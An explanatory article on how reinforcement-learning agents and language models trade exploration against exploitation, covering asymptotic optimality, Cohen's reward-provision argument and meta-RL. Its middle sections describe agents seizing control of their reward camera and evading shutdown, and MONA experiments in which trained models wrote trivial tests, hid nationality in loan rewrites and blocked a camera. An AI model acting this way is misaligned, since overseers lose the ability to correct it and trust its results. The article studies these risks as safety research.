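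Lattimore and Hutter introduced BayesExp, which applies the idea of bursts to a Bayesian agent, and Jan Leike revised it. In the version that Cohen and colleagues describe, the agent normally maximises expected reward, as AIXI does, but it also keeps calculating how much it expects a burst of exploration to change its beliefs. When this expected information gain is above a threshold, the agent ignores reward for the length of the burst and does whatever it expects to learn most from. The threshold falls over time, so smaller expected gains eventually trigger a burst too.

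The bursts become rarer because the agent has a limited amount to learn. In the running example, its initial uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and it can expect to learn no more than that over its whole life. On average, it can therefore have fewer than five bursts that are each expected to teach it at least 0.1 bits. Once no burst is expected to teach it much, its predictions about every course of action are nearly accurate and its choices are nearly optimal.

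A guarantee about the distant future doesn't account for what the agent loses in the meantime. In *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, Francetich and Kreps (2023) compared six exploration rules, including two that usually perform best in research on bandit problems. They explained why those two serve an infinitely patient agent well, but in simulations with discounting, both could do worse than rules that weigh exploration against exploitation more directly.

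Both standards also fail to penalize an agent for entering a trap, because they compare it with the best it could do from where it is now. An agent that has entered a state where every action gives zero reward still counts as optimal, because zero is the best it can get from there. Lattimore and Hutter point this out themselves and regard it as unavoidable for learning agents in environments with traps.

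### Why guaranteed learning leads to destruction or incapacity

Cohen and colleagues prove, roughly, that an agent exploring enough to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

The theorem covers any event, including destruction. An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps reaching some recognizable situation in which a particular course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible. For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent may keep having opportunities to cause the event, but the situations that offer them take up a vanishing share of its time.

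Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible. An agent with normal abilities, such as a person or an autopilot, always has some way to destroy itself. If it lost every such opportunity, it would lose most of its power to act, even though this may sound like safety.

The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, which the paper calls "No Heaven", is that no course of action brings the agent ever closer to receiving the maximum reward at every future step. The need for this assumption fits the ruin calculation, in which an agent with a nearly perfect safe option had almost no reason to take a risk.

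The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep repeating every sequence of actions that it could follow from a recurring situation. If the agent carries out one such sequence seven times and never does so again, there is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen but would give maximum reward forever after an eighth attempt. If that environment is the true one, the agent stays below the best achievable payoff by a fixed amount forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts.

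Some of those sequences are dangerous. If one of them destroys the agent 1% of the time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. As the attempts continue, its chance of survival approaches zero, unless it becomes unable to make them.

One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

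The agent is doomed by the requirement that it do well in every computable environment, including very strange ones. Patience is not the cause, since the result applies to any discount schedule. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that people already know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow and can do well without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty force the same choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The reader is right that a narrower range of possibilities would require less exploration, and the theorem gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed. However, someone has to decide which possibilities to exclude, and excluding the wrong one could be harmful for an agent in unfamiliar surroundings.

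### Bayesian caution or a mentor

In the same discussion Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and decision theory, asked why the paper ended by recommending research on the "parenting" of artificial agents rather than advising designers to aim for Bayes-optimality. Dai pointed out that the paper describes AIXI's decision to stop exploring as reasonable. Cohen answered that the simplest kind of parenting would be to help a Bayes-optimal agent. How much such an agent explores or learns depends on its prior, so little can be said about it in general. It handles the trade-off between learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal agent, but it is not guaranteed to strike the right balance. Parents could steer it towards situations where the trade-off is less severe.

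The ruin calculation supports Cohen's answer, because it shows that even an agent that plans perfectly depends on an accurate estimate of the risk for its safety. Suppose a trial has a 20% chance of ruining a Bayes-optimal agent, but the agent puts the risk at 5%. It will run the trial if it is patient enough.

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee normally maximises its expected discounted reward. At each step, it may instead let the mentor choose the action, with a probability that rises with how much it expects to learn from watching the mentor for various lengths of time. If Mentee's effective horizon is bounded, as it is with a constant γ, its probability of deferring falls to zero and its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. It may do better than the mentor, because it plans with what it has learned.

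The researchers tested Mentee on a grid of 100 cells, where some cells gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time and others were traps that gave −30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, including BayesExp and Inq. The other three agents all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The comparison favors Mentee because only its mentor knew where the traps were, but Mentee was designed to use such knowledge.

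Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and Cohen and colleagues don't claim that the agent is safe overall. Mentee may misjudge a situation and walk into a trap while exploiting. A mentor may also avoid dangerous actions only because they are too complicated or unfamiliar to think of, and may be unable to recognize them as dangerous. Deferring to such a mentor works better than asking it to veto the agent's own ideas.

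Another participant in the discussion suggested that an agent can explore safely by itself once it has a good model of the world. It can look for actions whose payoff is uncertain but which it is confident will do no permanent harm, as people do when they try a new dish. In the running example, these are experiments with an uncertain payoff and a q close to zero. The suggestion helps only after the agent has learned which actions those are. Before children have learned this, parents make their surroundings nearly ergodic, so that a child may break an arm but not a neck.

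### Experiments on the source of the reward

An experiment that is safe for the agent can still endanger people. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent may conclude that it should maximise the reward signal itself, and then take control of that signal.

Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. Suppose a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well. The first is that its reward equals the number on the box, and the second is that its reward equals the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a paper with a different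 number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will discard the first hypothesis. From then on, it will do best by making sure the camera reads a 1 forever, and it could always use more energy and resources to protect the camera from interference.

Cohen sets out six premises in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

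1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. The experiment that separates the hypotheses is cheap.
5. Some available course of action would give the agent lasting control over its reward.
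6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for that control.

The second and fourth premises are the conditions under which an agent gives up reward for information. Cohen illustrates the second with an agent that thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. This agent shouldn't run a test, but a longer horizon could change that. If a test reduced the agent's reward by 0.5 once, and the unlikely hypothesis, if true, would gain it 0.5 per step, the test would be worthwhile for an agent that cares about more than about a billion later steps.

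But people might notice this experiment and shut the agent down, and a longer horizon can't outweigh that risk of ruin. With the billion-to-one hypothesis, a very patient agent would accept a risk of only about one in a billion. If the agent instead earned 0.5 per step honestly and thought it equally likely that controlling the camera would yield 1 per step or nothing, it would accept a risk of up to one in three. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find a test that gives up little expected reward in most cases, so the fourth premise relies on the agent's ingenuity as well as its patience.

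The agent might not need to experiment, because it would learn the same thing if someone happened to block the camera. The fourth premise is therefore not strictly necessary, though without it the agent has to wait for this to happen by chance.

### Which horizon the argument needs

The argument depends mainly on a long objective horizon. Cohen says the behavior is optimal only for an agent with fairly long time horizons, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time a myopic agent cares about. The agent must also expect to keep operating, and it must plan far enough ahead to get from the experiment to the actions that secure the reward. As with the 80% test, a learned sense of which situations are promising could replace some of that lookahead.

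A short objective horizon does not stop an agent from learning. In the interview, Cohen distinguishes the period over which an agent cares about reward from the amount of past experience it can draw on. An agent that maximises only the current episode's reward can still use everything it learned in earlier episodes. It might already know that the camera determines its reward. It could then tamper with the camera without experimenting first, if it could do so quickly enough.

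Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent that cares only about the next hour trying to take over the world. But if the hour ends when a timer sends a signal, the agent could gain by disabling the timer, so designers should ask how long that would take. One of his proposals is to seal the agent in a room with a human operator and have it maximise only the reward it receives before the operator leaves. The agent might flatter or mislead the operator, but it would have no reason to plan for anything after the operator left.

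### Objections to the reward-provision argument

The most common objection is that training doesn't make an agent want reward. Reward selects among possible behaviors, and the resulting agent may pursue something else or have no concept of reward at all. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be trying to achieve. It can tamper with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward. The reply is strong for agents that must keep working out new goals from feedback, but weaker for systems whose goals are settled in training and that see no reward afterwards. Cohen accepts that such systems may exist, but expects them to be less useful for some tasks.

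Critics also point to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making this their conscious aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on what has actually happened. A training algorithm with a model of the world could also test behavior in imagined situations and much more quickly remove the habits that fail there. This is a reason to expect future training methods to optimize better, but it doesn't settle what goals the resulting agents would have.

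The third premise is false for some agents. Cohen thinks "I get reward for winning" would be a far simpler hypothesis for a chess program than any about the computer it runs on, and that the program would never use a move to test between them. He expects the difference in simplicity to be smaller for an agent whose job already requires it to understand computers and cameras.

Designers can also deliberately build agents that don't satisfy the second premise. Cohen describes a pessimistic agent that judges each course of action by the worst outcome among the hypotheses it still finds plausible. If it considers enough hypotheses, a novel action will always go badly under at least one of them, so the agent sticks to familiar behavior. Such an agent gives up useful experiments along with dangerous ones. Cohen claims only that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning is likely to lead to agents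 that satisfy the premise unless someone makes a special effort to avoid it.

### Costs that fall on others

The agent loses almost nothing by running the camera experiment, while people bear the consequences. This can also happen with much simpler experiments and without a long horizon. Suppose a trial of the uncertain option lowers the agent's reward by the usual 0.4 and does 2 points of harm to someone else. An agent whose reward leaves out the harm runs the trial whenever γ is above 0.889. If its reward included the harm, γ would have to exceed 0.98. Between these two values, the agent runs the trial even though the harm and its own loss together outweigh the benefit.

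The smaller the agent's share of the loss, the less patience it needs to run the trial. If it lost only 0.01 and others bore the rest, it would run the trial with any γ above 1/6, an effective horizon of 1.2 steps. Shortening an agent's horizon therefore prevents few experiments whose harm falls mostly on other people. To prevent them, the designer has to include the harm in the agent's reward or forbid the experiments.

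Leaving out benefits to others has the opposite effect, leading an agent to experiment too little. When several people can learn from one another's trials, each has a reason to let someone else run them, and in economic models the group generally experiments less than would be best for it. An AI system whose reward covers only its own task could make both mistakes, running experiments that damage other people's property and passing up ones that would mainly help its successors.

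A harmful experiment is therefore poor evidence that an agent has a long planning horizon. An agent that breaks into someone else's computer to find out how a test scores it may have distant plans for what it learns, but an agent that cared only about its score on that test would have the same reason to investigate.

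## Training on single attempts: what horizon it rewards

Developers rarely write an AI agent's horizon into it directly. In reinforcement learning, the horizon depends on which later rewards the training program counts when it judges an action. The agent attempts a task, choosing partly at random, and the program then calculates a return for the action at each step t:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r_T

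Here T is the last step of the episode. The program makes an action more likely if the return is higher than usual for that situation, and less likely if it is lower. This is called credit assignment. Because the sum stops at T, an action gets no credit for anything that happens after the episode ends.

### Information has to pay off within the attempt

Suppose the uncertain option in the running example is good in one episode out of ten, at random, and there is no discounting. In a 10-step episode, a trial on the first step gives up 0.4 in reward and gains 0.05 on each of the nine remaining steps, or 0.45 in total, so training reinforces it. A trial on the second step only breaks even, and any later trial lowers total reward. In episodes of nine steps or fewer, training never favors the trial, even if the agent's owner intends to use the better option for years.

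The result is different if the option has the same type in every episode. The agent will sometimes pick it by chance during training. If it is good, the program will reinforce that choice until the agent takes the option at once. The agent is then exploiting a fact that training has stored in its parameters, and it has learned nothing about when to investigate. Training on single attempts therefore teaches exploration only for facts that vary between attempts and that the agent can use before the attempt ends. (Some methods, such as the one in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), carry reward across attempts.)

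Training can also eliminate trials that are worth making. In a 20-step episode, a trial on the first step gains 10 one time in ten and loses 0.5 the other nine times, for an average gain of 0.55. The first ten trials have a 35% chance of all failing. If they do, the program will make trials rarer, which reduces the chance of a success that would correct the mistake.

### How the trainer's settings move the break-even point

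The discount factor γ and the episode length together limit the horizon. The table shows the γ needed to make a trial on the first step worthwhile, for the usual cost of 0.4 and for a total cost of 5.

| Steps in the episode | γ must exceed, for a cost of 0.4 | γ must exceed, for a cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | no γ is high enough | no γ is high enough |
| 10 | 0.976 | no γ is high enough |
| 20 | 0.903 | no γ is high enough |
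| 50 | 0.889 | no γ is high enough |
| 200 | 0.889 | 0.992 |
| 1,000 | 0.889 | 0.990 |

Lengthening the episode favors exploration only until the discount factor γ becomes the tighter limit on the planning horizon. At γ = 0.99, the discounted gains from the costly trial never add up to more than 4.95, so no episode is long enough to justify it.

Many tasks give a single reward at the end, such as one for a correct answer. If every attempt lasts the same number of steps, γ has no effect on the best choice, because it shrinks every possible final reward by the same factor. But γ matters if testing delays the end. Suppose the agent must choose once between the safe and uncertain options, and a perfect test delays the choice by one step. Testing is then worth 0.55γ, compared with 0.5 for choosing at once, so testing is better only if γ exceeds 0.909. If the test takes five steps, γ must exceed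 0.981.

A final reward also makes credit harder to assign, since it doesn't show which action earned it. A program that gives every action in a successful attempt the same credit will reinforce a useless test along with a useful one. Rewards at each step give more detail, but if the program credits each action with only its immediate reward, an experiment may look like a mistake.

The trainer can also penalize actions. A penalty of 0.1 on the trial raises the reward lost by trying to 0.5, so more than ten later steps must follow it instead of more than eight. If every action carries the same penalty and the episode has a fixed length, the penalty doesn't affect which action is best. For a language model, the penalty can apply to each token, the unit of text that the model reads and writes. At 0.0001 per token, a perfect test that uses 1,000 tokens loses 0.1 of reward, so the agent must use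 the answer more than twice for the test to be worthwhile. The penalty also applies to the tokens the agent uses to decide whether to run the test.

### Lower discount factors as a remedy for scarce data

Trainers may lower γ for reasons unrelated to exploration. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Nan Jiang and colleagues studied an agent that estimates how the world works from limited samples and then plans with that estimate. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes their main result, an upper limit on how much reward the agent loses by planning with a lower discount factor than the one its designer uses to evaluate it.

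One of the two sources of loss is the later reward that the agent neglects. This part of the loss is at most the largest possible reward per step multiplied by the difference between the two effective horizons. If the designer uses a discount factor of 0.99 and the agent plans with 0.9, the bound is 90 times the largest reward per step.

The other source of loss is error in the agent's model of the world. This loss shrinks as the agent collects more samples, but it grows with the number of strategies that could be optimal at the agent's discount factor. At γ = 0, an agent that knows the immediate rewards takes the highest one, so errors about what happens next don't affect its choice. At a higher γ, more strategies could be optimal, so the agent is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of the errors. Jiang and colleagues found that intermediate values of γ worked best, and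 that the best value rose as the model became more accurate. *POMRL* shows that good prior knowledge of how the world behaves also raises the best value.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, made the connection to overfitting more exact. Temporal-difference methods learn to predict future reward by comparing successive predictions. For several of these methods, they showed that lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularization term, a penalty that discourages fitting the data too closely. In their experiments, how well this worked depended strongly on the amount and distribution of the data.

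Lowering γ to limit the effect of an agent's errors may also make it refuse to experiment, even though an agent with little data often has the most to gain from an experiment. In the running example, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.85 to stabilize learning would stop the agent from trying the uncertain option. The trainer would then need another way to make it explore, such as a bonus.

### Calibrate-Then-Act: putting the cost of a test into the reward

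In the file-reading task described at the start, Ding and colleagues gave their language-model agent a reward of

R = d_u^U · d_c^C

for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. U is the number of unit tests the agent ran and C the number of times it ran code. The factors d_u and d_c are the shares of the reward that remain after each test and each run. The researchers varied their relative cost. When a test left 81% of the reward, a code run left 90%, 81%, 66% or 43%, depending on the setting.

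A test's cost and benefit both fall within one attempt, so this reward gives the agent a long enough horizon to learn the trade-off. The agent also needs to know how uncertain it is, so Ding and colleagues' method, Calibrate-Then-Act, gives it a list of probabilities in the prompt. For the file task, a small separate network estimated the probability of each possible format from the file's name.

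A second task asked factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. The agent could answer at once or first search a collection of documents. Searching multiplied its reward by γ, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.65, so it was worthwhile when γ times the chance of answering correctly after a search was at least the chance of answering correctly without one. The model's stated confidence in answering without a search had an average error of about 62 percentage points. The researchers fitted a correction that reduced the error to about 3 points and gave the model the corrected figure.

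The third task was a version of Pandora's box, with one prize in three boxes. The agent could guess a box or check one first, and each check multiplied the prize by γ. Ding and colleagues compared the choices of Qwen3-8B, a small model, with those of a reference strategy. When the model was given the probabilities and reasoned step by step, it matched the reference in 94% of cases. It matched in 23% without the probabilities, and in 20% with the probabilities but no reasoning. The reference strategy guesses as soon as one box's probability exceeds γ, which isn't always optimal. With three equally likely boxes and γ = 0.4, it checks first, for an expected reward of 0.27, when guessing at once would give 0.33. But the model's average reward of 0.625 was close to the reference's 0.649, so it had learned to use the probabilities.

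| Agent | Reward on questions | Reward on files |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.283 | 0.229 |
| Prompt with probabilities | 0.293 | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning | not tested | 0.259 |
| Reinforcement learning with probabilities | not tested | 0.268 |

On the questions, an agent that never searched scored 0.226 and one that always searched scored 0.213, so choosing case by case had a clear advantage. On the files, reinforcement learning alone raised the reward but did not teach the trade-off. The trained agent always ran a unit test before first running the code, even when running the code carried a smaller penalty than testing. The agent that also received the probabilities adjusted its behavior to the penalties.

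Adding the probabilities gave a statistically significant improvement over training alone in only two of the four cost settings, those where running code cost no more than a test. A fixed rule that used the same predictions and always ran code first did about as well as the trained agent in three of the four. When the probabilities were replaced with confidently wrong ones, the trained agent's reward fell to 0.203, well below the 0.259 from training alone.

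### Exploration by language models without special training

Most language-model agents have had no training on a task like Ding and colleagues' files, and researchers have tested how well such models explore when a prompt only describes the problem. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of its 500-round runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on and never returned to it.

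Only GPT-4 explored well on this problem, and only when the prompt hinted at exploration, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and summarized each button's average reward. With that prompt, it never pressed the best button in the second half of the 200 rounds in 3% of runs. This rose to 12% when the prompt gave the raw history instead of the summary.

These models are now old, but later studies have found similar early commitments. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models often settled on poor options if the prompt gave them a broad objective without telling them to explore. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that models explored too little both when two options gave rewards equally rarely and when one was clearly better. Making the models' output more random changed how their behavior looked but didn't make them learn faster. In *Do Multi-Agent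 LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models chose which of two other agents to give work to in each of 50 rounds. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and never reconsidered.

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed tasks with tempting dead ends. In one, the model searched a tree of hidden rewards. Some branches started well but barely improved, while others started badly but led to the highest rewards. The model was scored only on the best reward it found, so a poor result did no harm beyond using up one of its limited queries. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 58% of the maximum reward, compared with 94% for a simple rule that chose branches at random but favored promising ones. With 60 queries, GPT-5 reached 77% and the rule 97%.

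*Look Before You Leap* (2026) also reports that current models explore poorly in simulated worlds where an agent has to find things out, such as the hidden recipes of a crafting game, before it can act well. Training aimed specifically at exploration made agents better at the tasks themselves.

The most detailed recent study found that models sometimes explore too much and sometimes too little. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulated a laboratory with a budget of 60 noisy measurements. In each of 15 rounds, the model chose four candidates to test. It could test new ones or repeat a measurement to check whether a high reading was luck. Its score was the true value of the one candidate it picked at the end.

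On an artificial set of candidates, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used between 75% and 94% of their measurements to retest candidates they had already measured. Two simple reference rules used 24% and 38% this way. GPT-6.1 Sol was close to the rules at 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14%, so it often chose a winner based on a single measurement. All five models ended with a worse candidate than the simpler rule did. On data from a real protein, GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than that rule, though the lead was uncertain.

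### A short horizon or poor inference?

An agent can commit early because it has a short horizon or because its beliefs are mistaken. In the running example, an agent with γ = 0.85 refuses the trial because it discounts the later benefit too heavily. An agent with γ = 0.9 also refuses if it wrongly thinks the uncertain option has a 0.05 probability of being good, because at that probability the trial is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.947. Telling both agents that the probability is 0.1 changes only the second agent's decision.

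In several studies, giving a model different information improved its exploration, although its reward and the time left stayed the same. Krishnamurthy and colleagues provided summaries, and Ding and colleagues provided probabilities. Karim and Keon tested three possible reasons for the excessive repeats. Giving the models a running summary of the readings or a description of how good candidates cluster changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced it in all three models. On the protein data, without the list, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates, respectively, out of 160,000. With the list, their final choices closed most of the gap to the simple rule. The models had apparently repeated measurements because they failed to come up with new candidates. They also repeated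 measurements when every reading was exact, which isn't worthwhile at any horizon because a repeat adds no information.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, reached a similar conclusion using five leading models and seven datasets from chemistry and biology. Exploration was mentioned in 92% of the models' reasoning, but the models mostly proposed experiments close to ones they had already seen. The strength of a model's stated intention to explore did not correlate with how unusual its choices were. When the researchers removed the earlier results from the prompt, exploration returned. They therefore call the failure a gap in competence, not a preference. Another language model judged the intentions from the written reasoning, so this part of the evidence depends on that model's accuracy and on whether the reasoning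 reflects how the choices were actually made.

Prior associations can have the same effect, so an agent that commits early may simply be trusting a label. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that models explored less when the options had informative names. This improved results when the names matched the rewards and made results much worse when they didn't.

A short lookahead is still possible, because a model that considers only its next query may also stay close to its best result so far, even if it cares about the whole task. JafariRaviz and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among several independent runs improved the results, although they proved that this can't help an agent that already explores optimally. Each run had less time to use its discoveries, so a short horizon alone would not explain the improvement. Separate starts probably helped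 because the models had difficulty leaving a path once they had chosen it.

Single decisions are even weaker evidence. Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed models a history of 30 rounds and asked for the next choice. In two set-ups where models failed over whole runs, their single choices were within the range of standard algorithms. One of those algorithms chose the least-tried option 46% of the time on one kind of history and 9% on another, so no single rate is the right amount of exploration.

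### MONA: foresight from an overseer's approval

Some researchers want to shorten the horizon on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, were concerned about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. An agent that gets credit for later reward can learn to prepare a hack several steps in advance, and people may not recognize the preparation as harmful. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training with MONA reinforces each action according to

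r_MONA = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The program leaves out all later rewards, as if γ were 0. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only if each step earns enough reward or approval when the agent takes it.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. It received a high reward in training, but its code did badly on a separate set of proper tests. The model trained with MONA received less reward in training but wrote better code.

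In the second setting, a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application, then accept or reject the applicant based on the rewritten text. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that conveyed nationality through the tone of its rewrites, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants. The MONA model didn't do this, and it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

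The third setting was a simple grid in which the agent earned 1 for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. The agent could score twice by pushing one block in front of the camera. Like a costly experiment, this hack brings a small loss at first and a larger gain later, so a longer horizon makes both more attractive. The MONA agent pushed in one block and stopped, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this difference with the published code.

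Trainers can also choose a horizon in between by counting the rewards of the next M steps and replacing everything after that with approval. In the grid, a longer horizon generally improved performance but made the hack more likely. With errors added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it still succeeded without hacking over a range of horizons.

### When the overseer approves of an expensive experiment

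A MONA agent doesn't count the later benefits of an experiment, but it may still run one because the overseer counts them. The trial of the uncertain option has a total cost of 5, so the agent will run it if the overseer's approval for it is more than 5 higher than for the safe option. An overseer who agrees that the option has a 0.1 probability of being good will value the answer at 0.05 per later step, and so will approve strongly enough if the agent will use the answer on more than 100 steps. A far-sighted agent that doesn't discount would apply the same threshold.

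The decision then depends on the overseer's beliefs. If the overseer thinks the chance is only 1%, the answer seems worth 0.005 per step, and approval will be high enough only if more than 1,000 steps follow. An agent with good evidence that the chance is 10% has to persuade the overseer or give up the experiment. If the overseer instead overestimates the chance, the agent will run the experiment even if it knows that the result will be worthless.

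MONA's approval also makes a risky experiment easier to reinforce. The overseer assigns it before seeing the result, based on the expected value of the information, so the agent gets the same credit whether the trial fails or succeeds. With ordinary training, nine trials out of ten reduce the return.

The overseer must set the approval without waiting for the outcome. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how well an unchanging copy of the model did when it completed the task. The hidden references to nationality came back, because they helped the copy make profitable decisions. In the extreme case, an overseer who watches the whole attempt and bases approval on the final reward recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

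MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer into giving high approval, for example by exaggerating the value of an experiment. And removing the incentive for long-term plans from training doesn't guarantee that the agent won't make them, since a model may bring goals from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's argument that short-sighted training may still produce a system that pursues goals of its own.

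### Restricting long-term planning agents

MONA limits the horizon of a single training process. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a proposal in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) recommend a legal limit. They are concerned with long-term planning agents, especially those that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. Their central argument is that if such an agent aims to maximise its reward and people may withhold it, the agent has a strong incentive to remove people from the process when it can.

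They propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They don't want to rely on testing because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in such an agent. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, explains that a tester may have to give a system an opportunity to escape human control to find out whether it would.

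Both approaches make the agent less capable. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Leading players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. MONA would have struggled to produce it, because an overseer would not have approved of a move whose purpose nobody could see. Filan (2025), in an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, asks whether the method can produce AI that is smarter than people at all. Farquhar and colleagues think it can, since people can often recognize a good plan that they could not have devised. They accept that it will get less reward than ordinary training, and in 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time.

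The loss is greatest for experiments whose answers are costly to get and stay useful for a long time. The trial that costs 5 would gain an agent 45 over the next 1,000 steps, but training with a 100-step horizon would never reinforce it. An overseer could recover this gain by approving the trial, if the overseer could see its value in advance. This would not work for experiments that only the agent has reason to think worthwhile.

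A ban on long-term planning agents could exclude the approved experiments too, depending on how regulators define long-term planning. A MONA agent would fall outside a definition based on the rewards an agent maximises, but it could fall within one based on the length of the plans an agent carries out, even though a person judged every step. Cohen and colleagues' restriction applies only above a certain level of capability, so the benefits lost also depend on where regulators set that level and how many valuable long-term projects need a system above it.

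## Training across repeated attempts: when early exploration is rewarded

When training scores each attempt separately, an agent gets no credit for experiments that help only in later attempts. Developers can instead give the agent several attempts at the same task, let it remember what happened, and credit its early actions with reward from later attempts. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, because the agent learns how to learn.

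Meta-RL has two loops. In the inner loop, the agent makes several attempts at one task with an unknown feature, such as the layout of a maze. Its parameters don't change during these attempts, so it can improve only by remembering earlier ones. A language model usually does this by reading a record of the earlier attempts in its prompt. In the outer loop, the training program runs many such tasks and adjusts the parameters to raise the total reward. The unknown feature differs from task to task, so the agent has to learn how to find it.

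Suppose that each attempt in the running example lasts five steps. A trial on the first step gives up 0.4 and gains 0.05 on each of the four remaining steps, for a net loss of 0.2, so training on single attempts discourages it. Now let the agent make three attempts in which the uncertain option keeps the same type. If the agent remembers the result, it gains another 0.25 in each of the two later attempts, and the trial's net gain is 0.3. A trial at the start of the second attempt would gain only 0.05, and one at the start of the third would lose 0.2. Training across all three attempts therefore rewards the agent for exploring early and for no longer exploring by the last attempt.

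The training tasks also supply the agent's prior. An agent that maximises its average reward over many tasks does best if it assumes the next task comes from the same mix. If the uncertain option is good in a tenth of the training tasks, the agent should learn to explore as if the probability were 0.1. Suppose it is then used where only 1% of such options are good. A trial there is worthwhile only if more than 98 steps follow it, but the agent will probably still run one with 14 steps left, as it did in training.

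### How LaMer credits later attempts

LaMer, which *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* introduced in December 2025, applies meta-RL to language-model agents. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong and how to do better. It then starts again from the same position, with the reflection and a record of the attempt in its prompt. The return for an action at step t of attempt n is

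G_t⁽ⁿ⁾ = g_t⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σ γ_traj^(m−n) · g₀⁽ᵐ⁾

where the sum runs over the later attempts m. The first term, g_t⁽ⁿ⁾, is the reward from step t to the end of the current attempt, discounted by an ordinary within-episode factor, γ_step. The term g₀⁽ᵐ⁾ is the discounted reward of the whole of attempt m. The cross-episode discount factor, γ_traj, is the weight that training gives to reward earned in the next attempt, relative to the present one. If γ_traj is 0, only the first term is left, and the method rewards the same horizon as training on single attempts. The program also trains the reflections, using the reward from the attempt that follows.

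An invented example shows how γ_traj affects exploration. Suppose that exploring lowers the chance of success by 0.2 in the first of three attempts and raises it by 0.2 in each of the next two. Writing γ for the cross-episode factor, the return changes by

−0.2 + 0.2γ + 0.2γ²

so exploring pays when γ + γ² exceeds 1, which happens when γ is above about 0.62. At LaMer's default of 0.6, the agent would narrowly do better not to explore.

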